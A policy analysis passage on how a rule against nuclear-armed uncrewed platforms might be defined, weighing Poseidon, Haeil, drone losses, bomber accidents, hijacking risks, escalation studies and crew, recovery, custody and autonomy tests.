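Most of the evidence suggests that Poseidon is meant for a one-way attack from a submarine. Russia has built launch tubes for it and fitted it with a booster to leave them, and it was launched this way in the test that Putin described. Nilsen calls it a second-strike weapon, for use after the first exchange of warheads in a nuclear war. This fits with what Horowitz and colleagues expect, which is that states will accept riskier forms of autonomy when they fear losing their ability to retaliate. Russian officials worry that American missile defences could one day stop a weakened retaliatory strike, and Poseidon would pass beneath those defences.

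Used this way, Poseidon is a torpedo with a very long range. It stays with a crew until leaders decide to strike, and it is not meant to return. A rule that keeps nuclear weapons in human custody until the strike decision would not prohibit it, even if the weapon is alarming for other reasons.

Evidence that Russia would send Poseidon out to wait is much weaker. Dmitry Boltenkov, another Russian military analyst, told Izvestia that it could remain motionless somewhere in the ocean until a signal activated it, then begin its mission. Lenta.ru used the idea in the headline of *Российский ядерный «Посейдон» подежурит где-то в океане* (2026). In July, Alexander Stepanov, an academic at a Russian state university, had similarly spoken of several Poseidons on combat duty around the world's oceans, according to Life.ru's *Российские аппараты «Посейдон» обеспечат поражение всех целей в мировом океане*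 (2026). Both men were giving opinions about what the weapon could do, and neither cited an order, an exercise or a plan.

The phrase "combat duty in the ocean" is also ambiguous, because it could describe a Poseidon inside a patrolling submarine. One passage in the Izvestia account supports this more ordinary reading. Its experts expected Russia to build more carriers because at least one must always be at sea on combat duty. A navy that planned to leave its Poseidons waiting alone would have less need to keep a crewed submarine constantly on patrol.

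There are also engineering reasons to doubt that Poseidon could wait underwater for months. In the claimed test, the reactor started soon after launch. A vehicle that waited for months would have to shut its reactor down, or run it at very low power, and then raise power reliably with no engineer aboard. Arms control experts have suggested that Poseidon's reactor uses liquid metal as a coolant. If the metal is lead-bismuth, which the Soviet navy used in its Alfa-class submarines, it solidifies at about 125 degrees Celsius, so a dormant vehicle in cold water would need some way to keep it hot. Sodium and lead, the main alternatives, also solidify well above seawater temperature, at about 98 and 327 degrees. A few coolants, such as some sodium-potassium alloys, stay liquid in the cold, but Russia has not said which coolant Poseidon uses. These problems don't make waiting impossible, but Russia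 would have to demonstrate more than it has claimed so far.

The remaining possibility is a launcher on the seabed. A ship or submarine would lower a container holding the weapon and leave it there, and a later signal would open it. For years Russian and Western reports have described a project called Skif, usually as a ballistic missile that would lie on the seabed in such a container. Some analysts have used the name for a seabed version of Poseidon. No government has published a photograph of a Skif launcher in place, and Russia has not acknowledged deploying one.

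Russia owns ships that could place nuclear launchers on the seabed. Satellite images from 2021 show a special-purpose vessel, the Akademik Aleksandrov, carrying a Poseidon-sized object. The Belgorod's planned equipment includes deep-sea drones, a deep-diving minisubmarine and a submersible power plant for seabed sensors. But these ships also have other jobs, such as recovering test rounds and working on undersea cables, so owning them is weak evidence that Russia plans to deploy seabed nuclear launchers. The 1971 Seabed Treaty already restricts such launchers in many places.

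If Russia were to leave Poseidon waiting at sea or in a seabed container, it would separate the weapon from its crew before leaders had decided to strike. The drone would then be doing a ballistic missile submarine's job with nobody on board. It would look the same as a Poseidon in a submarine's tube, so a rule that bans or permits "Poseidon" by name would not distinguish between the two uses. A drafter who wants to cover the uncrewed use has to describe what a state does with the weapon.

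### Three to eight days in transit

Even a Poseidon fired straight at a target would leave time to reconsider the attack. Travelling its full claimed range of 10,000 kilometres would take 90 hours at 60 knots (about 111 kilometres an hour) or 77 hours at 70 knots. If its real speed is closer to 30 knots, about the top speed of the Khabarovsk, the journey would take 180 hours, or seven and a half days. An intercontinental ballistic missile covers a similar distance in roughly half an hour.

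The carrier submarine could shorten Poseidon's travel time by sailing closer to the target before launch. A 60-knot Poseidon launched from 2,000 kilometres away would arrive in 18 hours. But the submarine would have to move towards waters where an adversary's navy looks for it, and a long range is valuable mainly because it lets the carrier stay away from them.

Such a slow weapon is badly suited to destroying missiles or bombers before they can launch, since a government that detected it would have hours or days to respond. Retaliation is less urgent, which is one reason the weapon is described as second-strike. But even a week-long journey gives the victims no warning if nobody detects the vehicle before it explodes.

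Leaders who launch Poseidon might have several days to reconsider, provided that they can still communicate with it, whereas a ballistic missile launch leaves them no practical chance to do so. Within a week, governments might agree to a ceasefire or discover that the attack they were avenging never took place.

### Reaching a deep vehicle

Ordinary radio does not work under water, because seawater conducts electricity and absorbs the signal. Lower frequencies penetrate deeper. The strength of a radio wave's field falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value over a distance of roughly 250 metres divided by the square root of the frequency in hertz. Each further stretch of that length reduces it by the same proportion.

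Navies send orders to submarines at very low frequency, around 20,000 hertz. Seawater reduces a signal at that frequency to about 37% of its strength every 1.8 metres, so a submarine has to bring an antenna to within about 20 metres of the surface. Russia also has a transmitter near Murmansk, called ZEVS, that works at 82 hertz, in the extremely low frequency band. Its signal takes about 28 metres to weaken by the same proportion. It loses as much strength in 300 metres of water as the higher-frequency signal loses in 20, so a submarine can receive it at normal patrol depths.

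At Poseidon's claimed depth of 1,000 metres, the ZEVS signal would have weakened by the same proportion 36 times over, to less than a millionth of a billionth of its strength at the surface. No practical receiver could detect it.

Extremely low frequency radio also carries almost no information. The American system, which the navy shut down in 2004, needed about 15 minutes to send three letters and was mainly used to tell a submarine to come up and listen to a faster channel. Three letters could still be enough for a coded order to stop, if the designers had provided for one. But the link runs one way, because the transmitting antennas are tens of kilometres long, too long for a drone to carry. Moscow could therefore send the order without knowing whether the vehicle had received it.

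Sound travels much better than radio in deep water. In 1991 researchers lowered loudspeakers into the sea near Heard Island, in the southern Indian Ocean, and picked up the signal more than 15,000 kilometres away. A coded sound could in principle reach a Poseidon at full depth, though it would take nearly two hours to travel 10,000 kilometres. Russia would need powerful sound sources in the right places, and an adversary could listen to the signals or try to jam or imitate them. A drone moving at 60 knots would also have to detect a faint signal over its own noise.

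The vehicle could instead rise on a schedule to receive orders. If it did so every 12 hours during a 90-hour journey, Moscow would have seven chances to stop it, about 1,300 kilometres apart. Each ascent would take time and might expose the vehicle to detection. A floating antenna on a long cable would avoid these ascents, but dragging more than a kilometre of cable at high speed would be very difficult.

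A signal to wake a waiting Poseidon is probably easier to deliver than one to halt it in mid-ocean. The waiting drone could sit at a few hundred metres, where it can receive the ZEVS signal, and make almost no noise of its own. A seabed launcher could also have a cable to shore. Boltenkov's scenario is therefore technically plausible as far as communication goes.

Navies have had to solve this problem before. The American Mark 45, a nuclear torpedo that entered service in the 1960s, trailed a wire back to its submarine, and the warhead would explode only when the crew sent a signal along the wire. This kept the crew in control until detonation, but over a range of little more than ten kilometres, and no one can run such a wire across an ocean.

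Russia has published nothing that shows whether Poseidon can receive a recall order once under way. If it can't, launching it is as irreversible as launching a missile, though Poseidon takes longer to reach its target. If it can, Russia would have to decide what a recalled vehicle does next. It might sink itself, leaving a reactor and a warhead on the ocean floor, or wait for a ship to collect it. According to TWZ, a support ship probably retrieved the test rounds in 2023. Retrieving a live weapon after its reactor has run would be more dangerous, but if Russia learned to do it routinely, Poseidon would become a recoverable platform.

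### North Korea's Haeil

North Korea also claims to have a nuclear underwater drone, called Haeil ("tsunami"). State media revealed it in March 2023 and said the country had been developing it since 2012. According to the announcement, a crew on shore can launch it from a coast or port, or a surface ship can tow it out, so unlike Poseidon it does not need a crewed submarine. Its stated targets are major ports and groups of warships.

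State media published unusually precise results for the early tests. In the first, Haeil supposedly followed oval and figure-eight courses for 59 hours and 12 minutes at depths of 80 to 150 metres, after which a test warhead exploded under water. Later that month, a version called Haeil-1 reportedly covered 600 kilometres in just over 41 hours, and in April, Haeil-2 reportedly covered 1,000 kilometres in 71 hours. These last two results imply a speed of about eight knots, which is believable for a battery-powered vehicle. The distances would put South Korean ports and parts of Japan within reach. In January 2024, North Korea announced a test of another version, Haeil-5-23, without giving a distance or duration.

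Plausible figures don't prove that the tests happened. South Korea's military assessed in March 2023 that the North was developing an underwater drone but was at an early stage, and that its claims were probably exaggerated or fabricated. North Korea has released photographs of a large torpedo-shaped vehicle and showed examples at a parade in July 2023. In March 2023 it also displayed a small nuclear warhead beside a chart that listed Haeil among the weapons meant to carry it. These are good evidence of what North Korea wants people to believe, and fairly good evidence that some kind of vehicle exists, but they don't show that it can carry a working nuclear warhead for three days and then find a harbour.

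Haeil's looping test courses were probably a way to measure its endurance without leaving nearby waters, rather than evidence that it can wait at sea. State media presented them as simulating a longer distance. North Korea has not claimed that the drone can pause for permission to attack or be recalled, so on present evidence it is a slow one-way torpedo.

Even so, a North Korean leader might want a drone of this kind for reasons that don't apply in Moscow. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. A submarine captain at sea with nuclear weapons can disobey, whereas a drone on a quay stays under the supervision of whoever the leader has put in charge. This is a reason to watch for later versions that can wait, but not evidence that North Korea is building one.

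### Large American and Chinese drones

The United States and China are both building undersea drones large enough to carry heavy weapons, and neither has shown a nuclear one. The U.S. Navy's Orca is about 26 metres long with its payload section fitted. The navy ordered it mainly to lay mines, and Boeing delivered the first in December 2023. Orca runs on batteries and a diesel generator, so it has to come up regularly for air and can use a radio when it does. Its advertised range is about 12,000 kilometres, slightly more than the figure usually given for Poseidon. At three knots, roughly walking pace, it would take three months to cover that distance.

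The navy intends Orca to return from its missions and be reused. Putting a nuclear weapon in its payload bay would make it the clearest underwater example of what the proposed rule would prohibit, much clearer than Poseidon. No public plan or test suggests that anyone intends to do this.

Another American craft, Northrop Grumman's Manta Ray, is closer to Boltenkov's picture of a drone lying dormant in the ocean. Northrop Grumman says it can anchor itself to the seabed and hibernate on very little power. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the vehicle's propulsion and steering off southern California in February and March 2024, and it carried no weapons. Waiting under water for long periods is therefore a goal of ordinary drone research, and a rule that treated this ability as a sign of nuclear intent would catch many survey and surveillance craft.

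China showed two types of very large underwater drone at its September 2025 parade. Outside analysts estimated that one of them, the slender AJX002, was 18 to 20 metres long. Some commentators compared it with Poseidon, based on little more than its shape and size. But a long, thin hull suits almost any underwater vehicle, and China did not present the drone as nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered. Satellite images from 2025 also seem to show Chinese drones about 40 metres long on trials off Hainan, but the images don't reveal what is inside them.

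There is slightly better evidence of Chinese interest in nuclear propulsion. In 2022 researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published a design for a small disposable reactor that would drive a torpedo at more than 30 knots for about 200 hours, long enough to cross the Pacific. The torpedo, which existed only on paper, would then drop the reactor and attack on battery power with a conventional warhead. A rule that used the term "nuclear undersea drone" without specifying whether "nuclear" referred to the engine or the warhead would leave the status of such a torpedo open to argument.

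Conventional drones may matter more to nuclear stability in the near term. Horowitz and colleagues expect that autonomous craft could shadow or attack submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A government that feared losing its submarines this way might become more interested in weapons like Poseidon. A rule limited to nuclear-armed drones would not cover the craft that hunt those submarines.

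## Deciding what the rule should prevent

A rule against nuclear-armed uncrewed platforms could address at least four dangers. A state might lose a weapon, or an adversary might capture it. Someone might jam the platform's links, hack its software or send it false commands. An adversary might mistake a patrol for an attack. And leaders might take more risks because nobody is on board. The drafter has to decide which of these the rule should prevent, since a rule that reduces one danger may do very little about another. If the main worry is aircraft crashing with bombs aboard, for instance, the most effective rule would keep nuclear weapons off all aircraft in peacetime, including crewed ones.

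### Drones that flew away

In 2011 American operators lost contact with an RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone, over Afghanistan, and Iran obtained it. Iranian television showed the aircraft almost intact. Iran refused to return it and later displayed what it said were copies. If the drone had carried a nuclear bomb, Iran would have obtained the bomb too. Coded locks would have made it very hard to detonate, but Iranian engineers could still have studied the design and extracted the nuclear material.

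According to Depp and Scharre, the U.S. Army lost communications with a small drone in southern Arizona in 2017, and the drone flew more than 600 miles to the Denver area. A hiker found it in a tree more than a week later.

Militaries expect links to fail, so they usually program a drone that loses contact to circle until the link returns or to fly home. Horowitz and colleagues argue that such measures can't always guarantee control, citing the RQ-170. Two anecdotes aren't enough to estimate a failure rate, because nobody reports the many times a drone loses its link and flies home as planned. The Army drone was also light, with far less backup equipment than a bomber would have. But in both cases the fallback failed along with the link, and a nuclear-armed drone would depend on that fallback.

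If the software fails, commanders may have to destroy their own aircraft. In September 2009, an American fighter shot down an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, over northern Afghanistan after its operators lost control of it and it headed for the border. If the drone had been carrying a nuclear weapon, commanders would have had to choose between scattering plutonium on the ground and letting the weapon leave the country.

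A crew makes a large difference when an aircraft loses radio contact. The pilots can still read their instruments and fly home, and if they can't, they may be able to disable the weapon.

### Palomares, Thule and the flight from North Dakota

Crews have a much weaker record with other kinds of accident. On 17 January 1966 an American B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over the coast of Spain, killing seven of the eleven people on the two aircraft. Three of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs landed near the village of Palomares, where the conventional explosives in two of them went off and spread plutonium over the fields. The fourth sank in the Mediterranean, and the U.S. Navy took about 80 days to recover it.

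Pilots were flying both aircraft at Palomares, but they didn't prevent the collision or have time to do anything about the bombs. If the bomber had been uncrewed, fewer people would have died, but the weapons would have fallen in the same way. Automated refuelling might have prevented the collision or caused others, and there is no record of its use with nuclear weapons aboard from which to judge.

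Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a fire broke out in the cabin of a B-52 near Thule, an American base in Greenland, after someone on board put foam cushions close to a heating vent. The crew couldn't control the fire and bailed out, and one of the seven died. The bomber hit the sea ice with four hydrogen bombs, whose conventional explosives detonated and contaminated the area. A drone would have had no cushions or heated cabin, so this particular accident probably wouldn't have happened to one.

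The crew had a chance to prevent the third incident, the August 2007 flight of six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. According to press accounts of the investigation, the officer who checked the B-52's missiles before take-off looked only under the wing that held the unarmed ones. A full check would have stopped the flight, but so would a careful inspection by ground staff, which a drone could also receive.

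In one of these incidents the crew was helpless, in another it probably caused the accident, and in another it missed a mistake. These cases are weak support for a rule requiring crews. They are also a biased sample, because an aircrew that copes with an engine failure and lands with its bombs intact rarely makes the news. Nor can they be compared with a drone record, since no state is known to have built one up by flying recoverable drones with nuclear weapons. Many modern American warheads also use conventional explosives that are much harder to set off in a crash, so a repeat of Palomares might spread less plutonium.

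The United States kept its crews but ended its routine airborne patrols with nuclear weapons soon after the Thule crash. Ending the patrols removed the danger of another such crash more completely than any rule about crews could. A drafter concerned mainly with crashes should consider banning such patrols.

### How many aircraft a standing patrol would lose

The expected number of crashes from a patrol is the number of hours flown multiplied by the loss rate. A state that keeps one aircraft in the air at all times flies 8,760 hours a year, however often it swaps aircraft. At an illustrative rate of 2 losses per 100,000 flying hours, it would expect to lose about 0.18 aircraft a year. With four aircraft always in the air, it would expect to lose about 0.7 a year.

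Small annual risks add up over the life of a policy. Keeping one aircraft on patrol at all times for ten years would lead to an expected 1.75 losses. If losses happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is about 83 per cent.

Published U.S. Air Force mishap rates allow a rough comparison between real aircraft. Over its service life, the B-52 has had a little more than one "Class A" mishap, the most serious category, per 100,000 flight hours. The MQ-9's lifetime rate is very roughly three or four. The table uses 1.3 and 3.5 as round values.

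| Rate per 100,000 flying hours | One aircraft always in the air | Four aircraft always in the air |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 serious mishaps (roughly the B-52) | 0.11 a year | 0.46 a year |
| 2 losses (illustrative) | 0.18 a year | 0.70 a year |
| 3.5 serious mishaps (roughly the MQ-9) | 0.31 a year | 1.23 a year |

The top and bottom rows overstate the number of lost aircraft. A mishap counts as Class A if someone dies or suffers permanent total disability, if the aircraft is beyond repair, or if the damage costs more than a set amount, which for several years was $2.5 million. A bomber that ruins an engine but lands safely can appear in the same column as one that crashes. But mishap rates leave out aircraft that an enemy shoots down. An actual estimate would use the latest rates for destroyed aircraft and add a separate allowance for hostile fire.

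The MQ-9 is also a doubtful stand-in for a nuclear bomber. It has one engine, and the Air Force bought it partly because it was cheap enough that losing some was acceptable. An uncrewed B-21 would have the same engines and airframe as a crewed one, so its rate might be much closer to a bomber's. The difference between the rows reflects the price of the aircraft at least as much as whether they carry a crew.

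Cold War bomber patrols provide a rough check on the arithmetic. In the early 1960s the United States kept about a dozen B-52s in the air around the clock, or about 105,000 flight hours a year. At the illustrative rate, it would have lost about two bombers a year. Between January 1961 and January 1968, five B-52s crashed with nuclear weapons aboard, including one that was not on a standard patrol, an average of about 0.7 a year. The illustrative rate is therefore somewhat pessimistic for a large crewed bomber, but not absurd.

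Long endurance would reduce the risk of an accident a little, because take-off and landing are risky parts of a flight. A continuous patrol needs 365 take-offs a year with 24-hour flights, but about 110 with 80-hour flights. However, a drone that stays up longer needs more refuelling on each flight, and the Palomares accident began during mid-air refuelling. If longer endurance also leads a state to keep aircraft in the air all year when it would otherwise have left them on the ground, the total risk goes up even if the drone is as safe as a crewed bomber.

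### Hacking, jamming and false commands

The RQ-170 may also be a case of hostile interference. Iranian officials claimed that their forces had brought the drone down. An Iranian engineer told a journalist that they first jammed its communications, which made it switch to its return-home software. He said they then broadcast false satellite navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran while its software calculated that it was at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction, and no outsider has been able to establish which account is true.

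Iran's account is at least technically coherent, and it shows how software meant to bring a drone home safely when its link fails can give an attacker a reason to cut the link. In 2012 researchers at the University of Texas used false GPS signals to take a small helicopter drone off course in an authorised test. That drone relied on the unencrypted civilian signal. A bomber would be much harder to deceive, because it would use encrypted military signals and could check them against inertial sensors, which need no outside signal.

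Other public cases fall well short of a takeover. In 2009 American forces found that militants in Iraq had used cheap commercial software to record unencrypted video from Predator drones, but the militants couldn't steer the aircraft. In 2011 a virus infected computers at the Nevada base from which the Air Force flew many of its drones, but the flights continued. The case for worrying about hackers therefore rests mainly on reasoning about how drones work, with little support from actual incidents.

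Horowitz and colleagues argue that hacking is a greater danger when no one is on board. A crewed bomber also runs on software and can be hacked, but its crew can shut a system down or use a physical switch to isolate it from the rest of the aircraft. Without a crew, an intruder may meet no resistance on the aircraft. The intruder doesn't need a radio link, because someone could tamper with the drone on the ground or plant malicious code in the software that technicians use to maintain it.

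Taking control of the drone wouldn't give a hacker a working bomb if, as on American bombers, the authorisation code isn't kept on board. The hacker could much more easily crash the drone, land it somewhere friendly to them, or fly it towards another country's border, which could itself be enough to start a crisis.

A small state or an armed group could also hijack one nuclear power's drone and use it against another, hoping that the victim would blame the drone's owner. Specialists call this catalytic escalation: a third party sets two powers against each other. Horowitz and colleagues include it as a less likely, worst-case outcome. A drafter should do the same, because the hijacker would need enough skill to defeat a nuclear state's best security, and the owner would have strong reason to call the other government at once.

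Having a crew aboard makes the clearest difference to two dangers, loss of contact and false commands. They are therefore the best reasons for a rule that depends on whether a platform has a crew.

### A patrol that looks like an attack

An adversary watching a nuclear-armed drone approach can't tell whether the country that sent it has decided to strike. The drone might be on a routine patrol, sending a warning or beginning an attack, and its flight path could be the same in each case until the last few minutes. If the adversary fears losing its own weapons on the ground, it may feel it has to act before finding out.

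A crewed bomber creates most of this problem too, but its crew can communicate. Fighter pilots can intercept the bomber, call it on an emergency frequency and signal to the crew, who can answer and turn away. A remote operator could do some of this through a radio relay, but only while the link works. A drone that has lost its link and is following faulty software might fly straight at a border without responding.

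No state has publicly flown nuclear patrols with drones, so there is no record of anyone misreading one. The nearest evidence comes from other ambiguous military activity, such as Able Archer, a NATO command exercise in 1983. The Soviet Union allegedly raised the readiness of some forces during the exercise because its leaders feared that it was cover for a real attack. Horowitz and colleagues describe one source of that fear, a KGB computer program called VRYAN, which tracked the balance of power between the two sides and was meant to show when the Soviet Union needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that fitted the leadership's beliefs, and its results then reinforced those beliefs.

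The effect of a drone patrol would thus depend heavily on which government detected it. Officials in the United States worry most about a false alarm. Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack, according to research that Horowitz and colleagues cite, partly because they doubt that their early-warning systems would detect a sudden strike. A government that feared missing an attack would have more reason to treat an approaching drone as the start of an attack.

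An accident could also look like an attack. The B-52 that crashed near Thule was there partly to keep watch on the base's early-warning radar. Scott Sagan has argued that if the bomber had hit the base and one of its bombs had exploded, American commanders could have lost contact with the radar, received reports of a nuclear explosion and concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked. The bomber had a crew, and removing the crew would not have made that sequence less likely.

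A rule aimed at this danger would govern behaviour. States could announce patrols in advance, keep nuclear-armed aircraft a set distance from each other's borders and agree on a channel for urgent questions. These measures would be useful for crewed bombers too, and a ban on drones alone would leave most of the danger in place.

### What leaders risk when nobody is on board

Leaders may send drones where they would hesitate to send people, which would make incidents more common. They may also react less strongly when they lose a drone, which would make each incident less dangerous.

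Two shootdowns by Turkey in 2015 illustrate the weaker reaction to losing a drone. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American naval drone worth $130 million. President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike.

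Real incidents differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a crew. For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg therefore ran seven games with 28 players who had military experience. He randomly assigned them to teams of three to five, which each had 30 minutes to plan a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

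All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, but none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force, and one officer's team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Two of the teams that lost a crew also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, although they knew this could make the crisis worse.

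Seven games are too few for statistical conclusions, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers. He gave them a similar scenario and asked them to choose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. This suggests that the officers weren't reacting only to a death.

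*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, a 2016 survey by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier tested the public's reactions. Respondents answered three questions about a territorial dispute, half of them reading about drones and half about crewed aircraft. Of 259 Americans recruited online, 72 per cent would shoot down another country's drone over the disputed area, and 45 per cent would shoot down its crewed aircraft. If the other country shot down one of their aircraft first, only 23 per cent would avenge a drone by shooting down the next military plane that country sent, while 64 per cent would avenge a crewed aircraft. The sample wasn't nationally representative, but 656 people with more knowledge of military affairs gave very similar answers on retaliation.

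A sample of 263 people in India were much more willing than the Americans to retaliate for a lost drone, and the gap between their willingness to retaliate for drones and for crewed aircraft was not statistically significant. CNAS suggested that the long conflict with Pakistan over Kashmir might explain this. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and regularly confront each other in the air, so a drafter shouldn't assume that American restraint over lost drones applies there.

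A lower chance that each incident escalates could offset a larger number of incidents. If the American retaliation figures, 23 per cent for drones and 64 per cent for crewed aircraft, were the actual chances of escalation, drones would have to cause about 2.8 times as many incidents as crewed aircraft before the total number of escalations went up. Survey answers are not real probabilities, and nobody knows how many more incidents there would be. But the calculation shows why "leaders will take more risks" isn't enough to prove that drones make war more likely. Lin-Greenberg's later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), argues that drones make the use of force more frequent but less likely to grow into a wider conflict.

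None of the scenarios or questions in these studies mentioned nuclear weapons, and there is reason to doubt that the results would carry over. The players in the wargame treated the Predator as cheap and replaceable. One officer on a drone team said that for an extremely sensitive aircraft, the United States could send in special forces or carry out a strike, despite the high risk of escalation. A drone carrying a hydrogen bomb would be about as sensitive as an aircraft can get. Its owner might fight to recover the weapon, and the other side might attack it much sooner than it would attack a drone carrying only a camera.

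*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes another wargame, this one about autonomous systems in conventional conflicts. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. The game also suggested that crewed forces might deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones. If so, a drone patrol might be less convincing as a threat because its owner is risking so little. However, RAND called the work exploratory, and a conventional game can't establish how nuclear patrols would go.

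The evidence on risk-taking is therefore mixed, and most of it comes from Americans thinking about unarmed or conventional aircraft. A drafter can mention this danger but shouldn't make the rule depend on it.

### What uncrewed platforms could offer

Governments can have legitimate reasons to want nuclear-armed drones, and a ban would give up whatever benefits the drones have. The most important reason is a more secure second strike. A government with ten bombers at two airfields could lose all of them to a surprise attack. If it always kept two in the air, an attacker would have to find and destroy those as well, and might decide not to try.

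Leaders who trust that some of their weapons will survive have less reason to launch early. They can wait to see whether a warning is real, as Soviet leaders were supposed to be able to do with Perimeter. So a platform could make accidents more likely and still reduce the chance that leaders deliberately start a nuclear war in panic.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that if a country with few nuclear platforms used drones that could remain in the air or at sea for months, they would need to return to base less often than crewed bombers or submarines, and so would spend less time where an enemy could easily find them. Flights of that length are plausible as far as the airframe is concerned. The record for a refuelled flight is 64 days, set by a small Cessna that took off in 1958, although it carried a crew of two.

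Removing the crew would also prevent some human mistakes. Horowitz notes that tired, angry or badly trained people make errors that cost lives in war, and that algorithms might do better at some tasks. Stowing cushions near a heating vent on the Thule bomber and the careless check in 2007 were errors of this kind. But software can fail in other ways, and ground staff would still load the weapons.

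A government might also value a patrol that others can see. In October 1969 President Nixon ordered nuclear-armed B-52s to fly towards the Soviet Union, hoping that Moscow would press North Vietnam to end the war. A drone could keep up such a display for days. But the 1969 flights don't seem to have changed Soviet policy, so longer ones may not achieve much either.

Some of these benefits conflict. The same aircraft can't be a visible warning and a hidden reserve at the same time, because an adversary that can see it can also track it and perhaps shoot it down. States can also get much of the benefit already with crewed aircraft and submarines. The United States kept bombers permanently in the air in the 1960s, and several countries now keep missiles safe on crewed submarines. The states that would benefit most from drones are therefore those that can't afford good submarines or enough aircrew,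 and the benefit depends on the drone being reliable enough to carry a nuclear weapon without a crew.

### States that doubt they could retaliate

Horowitz and colleagues expect roughly that group of states to take the greatest risks with automation. They start with two ways a nuclear force can fail. It can act when it shouldn't, through an accident or a false alarm, or it can fail to act after a real attack. Automation and uncrewed platforms may increase the first risk while reducing the second. A government that thinks one surprise attack could disarm it may accept a higher chance of accidents, but one that is confident its submarines would survive gains little from that trade-off and has good reason to refuse it.

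Horowitz repeated the claim more generally in 2026. He expects that the more confidence a nuclear-armed state has in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. He adds that beliefs about technology also matter, because people tend to trust a new system too much while excitement is high and sometimes too little after it has improved. A frightened government that buys a drone during the early enthusiasm could therefore misjudge both its own vulnerability and how well the drone will work.

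Russia seems to fit the argument, because worries about American missile defences led it to develop Poseidon, a weapon it may be unable to recall. It is also an awkward example, because it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, including missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, and by most outside estimates it could retaliate after any attack. The theory can explain Poseidon only if what matters is how secure Russian leaders feel, which outsiders can't measure. The reasoning then risks becoming circular, with a risky weapon taken as proof that a government was afraid.

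Horowitz himself gives reasons to doubt the second-strike argument. Armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control, especially nuclear ones, and leaders dislike anything that limits their choices in a crisis. Most countries are therefore unlikely to build uncrewed nuclear systems if they expect to lose control over them. He treats Russia as a large exception, and says there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the wider dispute about AI and nuclear stability. The argument is best treated as a plausible prediction that fits one or two cases.

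If the prediction is right, the drafter most needs a promise from governments that may be reluctant to make one. The United States has submarines at sea, so it would give up very little by promising never to put nuclear weapons on drones. A government with a few bombers on well-known airfields might see such drones as protection against a first strike.

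## Defining an uncrewed nuclear platform

A crew helps most by preventing lost contact and false commands, which are most dangerous when a nuclear weapon is travelling before anyone has decided to use it. A good definition would cover that situation and little else. It would exclude ordinary missiles, because no nuclear-armed state will give up its missiles under a rule about drones.

### Four possible tests

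The simplest option is a crew test, under which the rule covers any nuclear-armed system with nobody on board. A drafter might choose this test because people beside a weapon can lock it, disable it or return it to base when the radio fails.

In 2024, Depp and Scharre proposed drawing the line at whether an uncrewed platform is recoverable. They want the Pentagon to adopt a policy that "nuclear weapons will not be placed aboard recoverable uncrewed platforms". They also call these platforms "two-way" and give bombers and undersea vehicles as examples. They base the proposal on a distinction between launching a missile and sending out a patrol.

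A custody test would prohibit a nuclear weapon from leaving people's physical custody before a strike decision. It would make a rule of Depp and Scharre's argument about surety, which they offer as a reason for their recovery test. The two tests give different answers when a one-way vehicle waits somewhere for orders.

An autonomy test would limit how much a nuclear-armed system may do without human input, because software might act on a mistake before anyone notices. American legislators have used similar language, as Depp and Scharre recount. A bill introduced in April 2023 would have denied money to any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". In the 1980s Congress passed a law requiring an "affirmative human decision" in strategic missile defence. Both texts are about the decision to fire, so neither would settle whether an uncrewed bomber may carry a nuclear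 bomb on patrol.

The table applies the four tests to the same ten cases. An autonomy test needs a threshold, so the last column uses one hour without human input as an example.

| Case | Crew test | Recovery test | Custody test | Autonomy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silo missile | Bans | Allows | Bans, if read literally | Allows, since the flight takes about half an hour |
| Air-launched cruise missile | Bans | Allows | Allows | Bans on a long flight |
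| B-21 with a crew | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| B-21 without a crew | Bans | Bans | Bans before a strike decision | Depends on the radio link |
| Nuclear-armed drone on patrol | Bans | Bans | Bans | Depends on the radio link |
| Poseidon fired at a target | Bans | Allows | Allows | Probably bans |
| Poseidon waiting at sea | Bans | Allows, unless Russia can retrieve it | Bans | Probably bans |
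| Burevestnik circling until it receives an order | Bans | Allows | Bans | Depends on the radio link |
| Uncrewed submarine carrying missiles | Bans | Bans | Bans | Probably bans |
| Driverless missile launcher | Bans | Bans | Bans, unless guards travel with it | Depends on the radio link |

The crew, recovery and custody tests all rule out nuclear-armed drones on patrol and uncrewed submarines, the cases most people have in mind. They give different results for missiles and for one-way vehicles that wait.

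### Where each test fails

The crew test bans every ballistic and cruise missile. A drafter could exempt missiles and apply the test only to launch platforms, but a silo is part of a launch platform too, and its officers work some distance away. If they count as the silo's crew, a drone's owner can argue that the officers at its ground station are the drone's crew.

The great advantage of the recovery test is that it excludes missiles. Its weakness is that it also excludes one-way vehicles that can wait on patrol. Depp and Scharre are clearly worried about such vehicles, since they call Poseidon an uncrewed platform that Russia could in principle send on patrol. Yet Russia could accept their wording, leave a Poseidon in the Atlantic and truthfully say that it never planned to recover the vehicle.

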